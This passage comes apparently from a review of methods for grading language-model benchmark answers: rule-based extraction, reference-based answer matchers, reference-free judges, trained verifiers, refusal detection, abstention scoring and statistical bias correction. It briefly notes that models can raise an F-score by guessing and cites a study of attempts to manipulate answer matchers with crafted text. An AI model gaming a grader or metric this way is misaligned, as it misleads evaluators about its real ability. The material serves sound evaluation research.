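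The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference. A phrase such as "the lines are parallel" can be worded in many ways, and a program built for formulas cannot compare them. Formatting differences, such as missing spaces or different separators, came next, followed by differences in notation, such as writing a range as an interval or as an inequality. Xu and colleagues' classification has seven broad categories and 31 narrower ones, which suggests that adding a few more rules would not solve the problem. A language model assigned the categories, so the order of the causes is less certain than the count.

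### Errors that differ between models

If a grader almost never accepts a wrong answer, a model's recorded accuracy is roughly its true accuracy multiplied by the grader's sensitivity, the share of that model's correct answers that the grader accepts. Sensitivity depends on how the model writes, so a weaker model can score higher than a stronger one. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly but often uses unusual notation, so the grader accepts only 85% of its correct answers. Its recorded accuracy is 68%. If model B answers 75% correctly and the grader accepts 95% of those answers, its recorded accuracy is about 71%.

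Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found much larger differences. On MATH, the program found no readable final answer in 92% of the responses from Llama-3 70B. The rules lowered its score by 73 points and moved it down 16 places among the 36 models. Llama-3 8B lost only 20 points and moved up slightly. The study's limit of 2,048 tokens per response explains little of the 70B model's loss, because the large language model judge marked most of the unreadable responses correct, so they had reached an answer.

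On the multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points and Qwen-3 4B lost 3, though both are from the same family. Almost all of the larger model's loss came after extraction, when the extracted text failed to match the correct option. An evaluator who checked only for missing answers would not have noticed the problem.

Rule-based graders may reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on two models that write out long chains of reasoning, lower than on weaker models. They attribute this to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers are more difficult to match by rule. In that case, a rule-based grader makes the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it is.

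## Using a language model to match answers to a reference

A language model can grade many responses that fixed rules can't, because it can recognise the reference answer inside a sentence or in different notation. In answer matching, a grading model called the matcher receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. The matcher doesn't have to answer the question itself.

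### From prompt to recorded grade

Chandak and colleagues' prompt is typical. It tells the matcher to check only whether the response matches the reference in the context of the question, not whether the response is correct. It also includes the human graders' rules on numerical tolerance and extra detail. The matcher reasons step by step and ends with a 0 or 1 between answer tags, which a short program reads and records as the grade.

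Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues add two instructions to their own prompt. The matcher must ignore the response's reasoning and compare only its final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning passes if its final answer matches the reference. The matcher must also not rely on outside knowledge. Chandak and colleagues hid some models' reasoning from the matcher by asking those models to put their final answer in tags and grading only the tagged text.

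A matcher's verdict can also need rules to extract it. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, asked four matchers to output only a score. Qwen3-4B often wrote an explanation anyway, so they allowed each matcher 200 tokens and used a regular expression to find the last number. Extracting a verdict is easier than extracting an answer from the original response, because the verdict has only two possible values.

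A reference-free judge sees only the question and the response, which makes its task much harder than a matcher's. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference is 0 J/K, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma-3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. A matcher can reject this answer by comparing it with the reference, but a judge has to know that "total" includes the surroundings. If it overlooks this, it will also calculate 2.89 J/K and accept the wrong answer.

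Chandak and colleagues tested how hard this kind of checking is by showing Qwen models each option of a multiple-choice question separately. A model passed only if it accepted the correct option and rejected all the others. The models' accuracy was close to what they achieved when writing the answer themselves, and the smaller models were worse at checking than at answering. The test is stricter than ordinary judging, since a ten-option question requires ten correct verdicts, but it suggests a judge will struggle with questions it cannot answer.

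### How matchers compare with judges and multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues wanted to replace multiple choice because of the shortcuts their blind test had revealed. Without seeing the questions, the Qwen3-4B model they had trained scored 83% on TruthfulQA, 41% on MMLU-Pro, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a set of questions that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems. It also scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, without seeing the questions or the images. However, a model that sees the whole question may not use these shortcuts.

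They first compared grading methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, using the rule-based program Math-Verify to get the true grades. To test the multiple-choice methods, they gave Qwen2.5-7B the same problems with answer options and compared its results with the true grades of its free-form answers.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
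| DeepSeek v3 as reference-free judge | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option checked separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, taking the option the model rates most likely as text | 0.07 |

Having a reference mattered more than the size of the grader. Without a reference, DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did far worse than a matcher with 1.7 billion. The gap between the two matchers means little, because Math-Verify rejects some correct answers and even a perfect matcher would disagree with it on those answers.

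Checking each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the matchers' 52%. But a pi of 0.43 at that accuracy means the method disagreed with the true grades on more than a quarter of the problems. Its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled, which might not happen with another model. With standard multiple choice, 85% of the errors were in one direction, giving credit for problems the model could not solve unaided.

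Rules can grade most MATH answers, so the more important test used questions answered in ordinary language. Two people graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions, 200 from each of four models, and 792 responses to GPQA-Diamond, where each model answered all 198 questions. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes on the four responses to each GPQA-Diamond question. The comparison with automatic graders covered only questions with unique answers, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

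On both benchmarks, the larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 matchers came close. Every reference-free judge did worse. More than 80% of the errors by the strongest judges, DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were false positives.

The human graders also used the reference, because few people could judge such a wide range of expert questions unaided. The results therefore show that matchers compare answers as people do, but not that the grades are correct. A wrong reference would mislead both the person and the matcher, and it would lower the score of a judge that used the right answer instead.

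### Rankings, cost and limits

Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed the models' ranking, even on the filtered questions. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Several small commercial models rose, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers tuned these models for conversation, where questions don't come with a list of options.

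The choice of matcher mattered much less. DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B produced slightly different rankings, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and no matcher visibly favoured models from its own family. Chandak and colleagues still recommend using one matcher for each benchmark so that later scores remain comparable.

Answer matching can cost less than multiple choice. Across 17 models, most of the cost came from generating responses, and every model wrote longer responses when given options. A model typically solves the problem first, and if its answer isn't among the options, it tries again or works through the options one by one. With DeepSeek v3 as the matcher, the total cost was no higher than for multiple choice, and with Llama 4 Scout it was lower. Grading by rule is cheaper than using either matcher.

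Chandak and colleagues consider matching unsuitable for tasks such as translation, summarisation and programming, so they exclude these as well as questions with several correct answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows how a reference can make grading worse in such cases. A judge checking summaries of news articles for errors wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a good summary written by a person. An article has many good summaries, so a sentence can be accurate without resembling anything in the reference.

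Newer models have also replaced those in the study, both as graders and as models to test. Chandak and colleagues found that older models were poor matchers, so current ones may do better than these results suggest. But newer models' responses may also be harder to compare with the references. An evaluator therefore needs to check a matcher on responses from the models under test.

### When a weak grader beats a strong one

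*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined who should write the reference. It compared judges that had no reference, judges that used their own answer as the reference, and judges that used a reference written or corrected by people. Six models each answered 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Of the questions, 160 were new ones about business and finance, and the other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older conversational benchmark. Three analysts graded each response and marked it wrong if any part was wrong, a stricter standard than comparing final answers.

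MT-Bench came with references that GPT-4 had written, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 made a sign error and concluded that the area was 0 and the triangle did not exist.

The table shows Cohen's kappa between the human grades and those of three of the judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly when tested on it.

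| Judge | Questions | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| | Answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | Answered incorrectly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | All | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| | Answered correctly | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | Answered incorrectly | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
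| | Answered correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | Answered incorrectly | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Without a human reference, all three judges did much worse on questions they could not answer. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, which could explain part of the drop, but with the same mix, agreement on those questions was far higher when the judges had human references. If a judge can answer most of the questions in a test, its average agreement can be high despite this weakness.

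A reference can make up for a weak grader, but not on every task. Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, ahead of GPT-4o with its own answers at 0.52, and they present this as a weaker judge beating a stronger one. The order reversed when they showed the judges one correct and one incorrect response and asked which was better. On that task, GPT-4o with its own answers reached 0.64 and Qwen with human references reached 0.56.

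A language model can write the references, as long as people check them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached a kappa of 0.61 when given its verified answers as references and 0.69 when given human ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Checking is usually faster than writing, and each of the new finance questions took about an hour to create. However, a judge tends to grade its own responses more leniently when the reference is also its own answer.

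Giving the reference to a language model judge works better than measuring each response's similarity to it. Krumdick and colleagues also tried choosing whichever of two responses was more similar to the human reference. The best similarity measure reached a kappa of 0.38, while the worst judge with the same references reached 0.50.

### Matchers built for the job

A general-purpose model can be slow or expensive as a matcher, so several groups have trained smaller ones. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 19 models on 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and people reviewed the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels differed. Chen and colleagues then added variations, such as equivalent formulas and different ways of introducing an answer. They trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 43,000 examples.

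The smallest xVerify model agreed with the human-checked labels on 96.9% of the test set, about the same as GPT-4o, which cost between $13 and $20 to run as a judge on that set. The best rule-based program reached 79.6%. On a second test set, with datasets that xVerify had not trained on, the smallest model reached 95.5% overall but only 91.9% in mathematics. Both sets contain only objective questions: multiple choice, mathematics, short factual answers and classification.

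Language models made more grading errors when answers were harder to compare. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 2,500 responses in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general knowledge. They favoured responses on which five language models disagreed, and rewrote some answers in equivalent forms, for example by factorising a formula. The 8-billion-parameter xVerify model graded 75.2% of the responses correctly, and GPT-5 graded 84.9% correctly. GPT-5's accuracy was below 50% on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics.

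Half the responses in the test were correct, so 75.2% accuracy corresponds to a Youden's J of about 0.5. The matcher would probably do better on an ordinary benchmark, which contains fewer difficult comparisons.

xVerify outputs a single token, and Zheng and colleagues attribute its weakness to this lack of reasoning. They trained their own matcher, SCI-Verifier, to write a short argument before its verdict. The larger version, which also has 8 billion parameters, uses about 490 tokens and was right on 86.3% of the test. Its training data came from the same process as the test, which probably helped. On two test sets from other groups, it scored 93.0% and 90.3%, while GPT-5 scored 91.8% and 90.4%.

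Tools can also help with difficult comparisons. CoSineVerifier runs calculations and converts units before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues' system, AutoVerifier, instead uses a model to write reusable code. First, a language model grades 5,000 practice examples. Another model then groups the errors and proposes rules to prevent them. The system adds a rule as code only if it introduces no new errors on the practice examples. Rules that need judgment become advice in the matcher's prompt.

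One rule handles missing units. For example, if a question asks for a torque in newton metres and the reference is 6.79 Nm, the response "6.79" is correct because the question specifies the unit. The rule returns no verdict if the response contains several final numbers or an unrecognised unit. When no rule returns a verdict, GPT-5.4-Mini grades the response.

AutoVerifier averaged 93.05% accuracy across four test sets, compared with 91.03% for GPT-5.4-Mini with the test sets' standard prompts. The improved prompt alone reached 91.29%, so most of the gain came from the code. The rules decided 32% of the 8,295 examples without calling the model, and all of those decisions matched the labels. On three of the sets, AutoVerifier averaged 93.03% and CoSineVerifier averaged 92.73%.

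Matcher errors account for only part of the remaining 7%. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 disagreements between AutoVerifier and the labels, and attributed 53 to ambiguous questions or faulty labels and 27 to the verifier. If those proportions hold generally, the verifier's true error rate is between 2% and 3%. That estimate excludes cases where the verifier and the label are wrong in the same way.

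The test sets also exclude some of the difficult cases that an evaluator will meet. Zheng and colleagues kept only items on which the human experts fully agreed. AutoVerifier covers right-or-wrong grading against a single reference, with multiple references and detailed marking schemes left to future work. The scores are raw accuracies, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) criticises the common practice of validating judges by such figures. A matcher with 93% accuracy on these sets could do better or worse on a new benchmark, depending on how clear the benchmark's questions are.

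### The errors that remain

Reference-free judges tend to be lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports this from experiments in three languages. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study by AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports an extreme case in which 14 models evaluated feedback on faulty student programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback, which puts J below 0.25. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, wrong acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the best three judges' errors.

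With a reference, a grading model often wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model's grades with human grades for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The model wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. It marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while people marked 72.0% correct. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the grader required.

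Incomplete references can have the same effect. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based grading of 624 answers produced 66 wrong rejections and 5 wrong acceptances, and most of the wrong rejections happened because the reference left out an acceptable answer. Judges gave such answers much higher scores when they also had relevant facts from a search. These error counts suggest that an evaluator can usually trust a match and should use any checking time on the rejections.

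Small matchers can still be far too lenient. In Khatore and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2 2B sometimes marked every response in a group of GPQA-Diamond questions correct. The smaller 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 matcher did well on MATH, so size alone doesn't show whether a matcher is reliable. Deliberate manipulation seems to be a lesser concern, since the text manipulations Khatore and colleagues tested generally did not raise the scores matchers gave.

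A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references with deliberate errors, kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. The judges could apparently ignore an irrelevant reference, but a plausible wrong one led them to reject correct responses.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports the same effect when models mark physics answers. Giving GPT-5.2 the official solution reduced its average error from 13% to 8% of the available marks. When given a deliberately false solution, models gave some correct answers almost no marks, but they still ranked the answers fairly well.

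Matchers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges given altered references often failed to grade by them. The problem almost disappeared when the altered reference agreed with the judge's existing beliefs. A matcher may therefore follow a false reference on an obscure question and reject a true one that contradicts its outdated knowledge. The instruction to ignore outside knowledge is meant to keep the matcher from rejecting true references, but it also makes the matcher more likely to follow false ones.

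The wording of the prompt can also change the grades. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their prompt with a version of xVerify's, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on one test set fell from 88.7% to 75.4%, while SCI-Verifier's fell by less than a percentage point. The same change raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by almost 8 points on one test set and lowered it by more than 6 on another. No single wording was best, so a published error rate applies to a particular matcher with a particular prompt.

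A matcher can grade the same response differently on different runs, even with the same prompt. Chandak and colleagues limited this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Krumdick and colleagues instead ran each judge five times and took the majority verdict. If a matcher were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 99% of the time. In practice, when a matcher grades an answer wrongly, it often does so on every run, and neither voting nor a temperature of zero will correct that.

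Graders also tend to make more errors on difficult questions, but which questions are difficult depends on the grader. A judge without a reference has difficulty with questions it cannot answer itself. A good reference largely removes this problem. When GPT-4o graded with human references, it agreed with people at least as well on the questions it had got wrong as on those it had got right. A matcher has difficulty when the answers are hard to compare. A routine physics problem can therefore be harder to grade than a hard history question whose answer is a name, because the response and reference may contain different forms of the same formula.

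## Refusals, hedged answers and missing grades

A grader can compare a response with a reference only if the response contains an answer. When it doesn't, a grade of "incorrect" can cover very different cases. The model may have declined on policy grounds, admitted that it doesn't know, hedged between two names, or given half of what the question asked for. It may also have produced nothing usable because it reached its length limit, repeated itself endlessly, or wrote something that no program could read. Sometimes the response is fine but the grading model returns no valid verdict.

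It matters which of these events occurred, because some are evidence about the model and others only about the test. For example, a higher length limit may let a cut-off response finish, but it won't help a model that doesn't know the answer.

Even plain refusals take some care to classify. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected 3,200 responses from 16 models to harmful requests. They recorded whether each response delivered all, part or none of what the user asked for, because some responses state a refusal and then comply. They also sorted the refusals by stated reason: inability, company policy, ethics, or none. GPT-5.5, using the same scheme, matched the human labels for how much was delivered on 95 of 100 responses and for the reason on 72 of 77. In 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request and there was no response text. A program could easily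 treat that as a lost connection and skip the question.

### What each score rewards

Suppose a model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and refuses the other 150. Its accuracy is 65% if refusals count as wrong and 76.5% if the evaluator drops them. Both figures are valid. The first is the chance that a question gets a correct answer, and the second is the chance that an answer is correct when the model gives one.

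SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which keeps both figures available. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference and doesn't contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even tentatively. It is not attempted if it neither gives the full reference nor contradicts it. Hedging alone doesn't change the grade. A model asked to name Barack Obama's children can say it isn't sure and still be correct if it names Malia and Sasha. "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a response that names Malia and admits not knowing the other child is not attempted.

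Later graders define these grades differently. The original prompt marks a response incorrect if it lists three possible pairs of names without choosing one. Haas and colleagues changed this to not attempted, so that listing guesses never earns a point. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) marks incomplete answers incorrect and very vague ones not attempted. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) grades an empty output as not attempted, so a technical failure gets the same grade as caution. It counts even a random guess as an attempt.

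Wei and colleagues combine the two accuracies into an F-score, their harmonic mean. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n questions not attempted, it is:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

In the example, the F-score is 1,300/1,850, or 70.3%. One more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, or about 35% here. That is well below the 50% threshold Wei and colleagues give when they warn that a model can raise its F-score by guessing.

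They also describe a score without this loophole, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p). To choose p, the evaluator has to decide how bad a wrong answer is.

| Score | Value in the example | A guess helps if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correct | 65% | 0% |
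| Correct given attempted | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| F-score | 70.3% | 35.1% |
| Penalty score, p = 1 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Penalty score, p = 9 | −1.15 | 90% |

The choice of score can change how models rank. Of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4 came ninth on overall accuracy (19.2%), seventh on F-score and second on accuracy given an attempt (54.1%). It attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 attempted 99.3% and was right about 40% of the time, both overall and given an attempt. Because the two models attempted different sets of questions, some of Opus 4's advantage on accuracy given an attempt comes from skipping harder questions, if those were mostly the ones it declined.

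### Detecting refusals

Separate scores are useful only if the grader can distinguish a refusal from an answer. It can in the simplest cases. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grader on two. But when Haas and colleagues graded responses ten times each, they found that soft refusals were a recurring pattern among those with the most conflicting grades. One question asks how many years Burt worked in the Optics and Design department in the television series *Severance*. The reference is 7, and a model replied that the show never gives an exact number but that he had been there a very long time. This reply combines an admission of ignorance with a false claim about the show.

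Many studies detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with WildGuard, a trained classifier, on responses to XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. On the 401 of 450 responses that all three human annotators labeled the same way, phrase matching agreed with the annotators 90.0% of the time and WildGuard did so 96.3% of the time. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority label for 89.5%, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 89.7% to 95.3%. In one disputed response, about killing bed bugs, the model says it can't give specific pest control advice and then offers general information.

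Phrase matching can miss refusals because of a single character. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about situations involving American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. In one of their two datasets, the search missed 20 refusals that Llama 3.1 8B had written with a curved apostrophe, all in response to North Korean prompts. Fixing this raised the number of refusals counted from 71 to 91, and the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15, which looks like a minor difference, to 1.76.

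Language models can recognise less formulaic refusals, but they also miss some. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. It defined abstention broadly, to include partial answers and responses that correct a false premise. When possible judges were compared with human labels, Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.75, so it missed a quarter of the real abstentions. The paper adopted the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83, because it was cheaper and about as accurate overall.

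The smaller judge may also give a better estimate of the abstention rate. At these error rates, if 150 responses were real abstentions, the 70B judge would label about 120 responses as abstentions and the 8B judge about 145, because the 8B judge's false positives nearly offset the abstentions it misses. This balance would change on a benchmark with rarer abstentions. The judge's prompt also stated whether the question called for abstention, which may have biased the verdicts towards matching that information.

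A refusal detector also needs to be tested on enough refusals. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges whether translated versions of the same response were refusals. On topics such as financial advice, where refusals were very rare, Gemma's verdicts agreed across languages 99.9% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0. On violent and criminal requests, where refusals were common, its raw agreement was slightly lower, at 98.4%, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0.96.

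### When the grader returns no verdict

AbstentionBench uses a second judge to decide whether answers are correct. If that judge outputs anything except "correct" or "incorrect", Kirichenko and colleagues leave the response out of the accuracy calculation. In their experiments on mathematics and science questions, they told the judge to output "incorrect" when a response was empty or the case was unclear, to reduce the number of invalid verdicts. An unclear case can therefore be excluded from one accuracy figure but counted as an error in another within the same benchmark.

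*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* audited four graders on up to 427 answers each. People judged 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" to be correct, though these percentages are rough because each grader gave that verdict to only 9 to 28 answers. These verdicts were also among the least repeatable, and a second run often gave the same answer a different verdict.

The study's own grader, FactForm, is designed to turn uncertainty into a score. It first searches Wikipedia using only the question, and a language model summarises the results in a short factual note. Because the search never uses the response, a wrong answer cannot steer it towards supporting evidence. A grading model then fills in a form with five fields:

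1. Does the response commit to one answer, several or none?
2. Is that answer equivalent to a reference, more specific, coarser, partial or different?
3. If it doesn't match, does the note support it, contradict it or leave the matter open?
4. If the answer is different and the note leaves the matter open, does the grading model itself believe the answer is correct?
5. Does the response say anything false about the very thing the question asks?

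A program, not the model, converts the completed form into a score.

| Result on the form | Score |
|---|---|
| No substantive answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 |
| Equivalent to a reference, or more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Coarser than every reference, note silent | 0.85 |
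| Only some of the requested items, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different, note silent, model believes it correct | 0.75 |
| Different, note silent, model unsure | 0.5 |
| Different, note silent, model believes it incorrect | 0 |

A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 90% of the resulting score plus 10% of the model's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. One question is where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the response was "Melbourne". The note supported Melbourne, and the response scored 0.98. If the note had neither supported nor contradicted this coarser answer, and the estimated probability had been 0.9, the score would have been 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

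The study tested FactForm on 998 new answers to trivia and search questions, 400 of which people labelled. FactForm's balanced error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders, a language model that graded using only the references. Balanced error is the average of the mean score given to incorrect answers and the mean shortfall from 1 for correct answers. Most of the improvement came from correct answers that were missing from the references. On answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked correct, the reference-only grader did better, with an error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. FactForm also cost about four times as much.

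FactForm's scores for hedged answers are debatable. It gives responses with several candidate answers only 0.25, although people judged 69% of them correct. These responses made up 2% of the answers and 13% of the balanced error. Changing their score to 0 or 0.5 barely affected the overall result, probably because they were so rare.

FactForm largely eliminated missing scores. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced the original grading model, it left 8% to 13% of answers unscored under three ordinary prompts and 0.1% under FactForm. The ordinary prompts let it flag an answer as unresolved. It isn't clear that FactForm was more accurate with Terra. Depending on whether the skipped answers would have been graded correctly, the ordinary graders' balanced error could be between 0.046 and 0.182, while FactForm's was between 0.095 and 0.101.

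### Why dropped responses bias the score

Terra seems to have left the difficult responses ungraded, so dropping them probably does more harm than dropping a random selection would. The original model's ordinary graders had a balanced error of 0.056 to 0.059 on the labelled answers that Terra scored under every prompt, about half their error on all the labelled answers. A grader can therefore look more accurate than it is if its developers test it only on the responses it graded.

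The effect on a model's score depends on the true accuracy of the missing responses:

error from dropping = share missing × (accuracy on graded responses − accuracy on missing responses)

Suppose 650 of 1,000 responses are correct and the grader gives no verdict on 100 of them. If 85 of those 100 are correct, in line with the audit, the accuracy on the other 900 is 565/900, or 62.8%. Dropping the missing responses therefore lowers the score by 2.2 points from the true 65%, and counting them as incorrect lowers it by 8.5. An evaluator who knows nothing about the 100 can still bound the accuracy between 56.5% and 66.5%, and can remove the remaining uncertainty by having a person grade them.

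Refusals are different because they contain no answer that a better grader could mark correct. Whether to include them depends on what the score should measure, but the decision can change a study's conclusion. The FactForm study also compared ways of estimating how likely a model's answers are to be correct. In one comparison, the difference was 0.017 on the study's error measure, with a 95% interval that included zero. Counting 32 abstentions as failures raised the difference to 0.051, and the interval no longer included zero.

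Refusals can also fall unevenly across the questions. In Kashif and colleagues' two datasets, all the refusals came from one of the three models, mostly on North Korean prompts, so dropping them removed evidence of unequal treatment. Including them didn't reveal the unequal treatment either, because the judges that could distinguish biased from unbiased responses rated most refusals as unbiased. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates separately for each group, with another category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

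When refusals become more common as questions get harder, they can also bias an estimate from a sample. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the earlier example divide evenly into easy and hard ones:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500 easy questions** | 450 | 30 | 20 | 93.8% |
| **500 hard questions** | 200 | 170 | 130 | 54.1% |

An evaluator samples the easy and hard groups separately, replaces every refused question with another from the same group, and averages the two accuracies because the groups are the same size. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches 73.9%, rather than the overall accuracy of 65% or the 76.5% accuracy on attempted questions. Equal weights are wrong for estimating accuracy on attempted questions because the model attempted 480 easy questions and only 370 hard ones.

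The evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping refused questions in the sample and recording them as refusals. Of all questions, the model then answers 90% correctly in the easy group and 40% in the hard group, an average of 65%. It attempts 96% and 74%, an average of 85%. Dividing 65% by 85% gives the accuracy on attempted questions, 76.5%.

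## How grading errors bias a score and how the bias is corrected

Grading errors shift a model's score by an amount that depends on the model's true accuracy and on the grader's sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator who knows those two rates can calculate the shift and remove it. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the rates from a calibration set of responses graded by both people and the automatic grader. These estimates add errors that can be larger than the original shift.

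### Why low scores rise and high scores fall

Let t be the model's true accuracy, q1 the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The grader accepts a share q1 of the correct responses and a share 1 − q0 of the incorrect ones, so the expected recorded score is:

p = q1 t + (1 − q0)(1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives a straight line whose slope is Youden's J, or q1 + q0 − 1:

p = J t + (1 − q0)

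Suppose a model answers 65% of questions correctly and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. J is then 0.8, and the expected score is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.62. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader rejects 65 of the 650 correct ones and accepts 35 of the 350 incorrect ones, a net loss of 30. The same grader has a different effect on other models:

| True accuracy | Correct responses rejected, per 1,000 | Incorrect responses accepted, per 1,000 | Recorded score |
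|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 26% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 65% | 65 | 35 | 62% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 82% |

Grading errors tend to raise a weak model's score, because the grader has many wrong answers to accept by mistake, and lower a strong model's score, because it has many right answers to reject. These errors cancel when the true accuracy is (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 50% here. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, they cancel at 75%. The grader of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* rarely accepted a wrong answer, so its errors would cancel at an accuracy of about 18%, and it lowers almost any score above that.

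Grading more questions doesn't remove this bias. In the 65% example, the standard error of the recorded score is 1.5 points with 1,000 questions and 0.5 with 10,000, but the score still centres on 62%. With 10,000 questions, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from 61% to 63% and miss the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on 1,000 responses, at 21 true accuracies from 0 to 1. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true value, except at a few of those accuracies.

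### Reversing the formula

Solving the equation for t gives the correction:

t = (p + q0 − 1) / J

In the example, this is (0.62 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.65. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Their 1978 paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, shows that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and gives the adjustment.

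The correction fails if J is 0, as it is for a grader that flips a coin, because the formula divides by J. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, an epidemiology tutorial, points out that such grades contain no information about accuracy.

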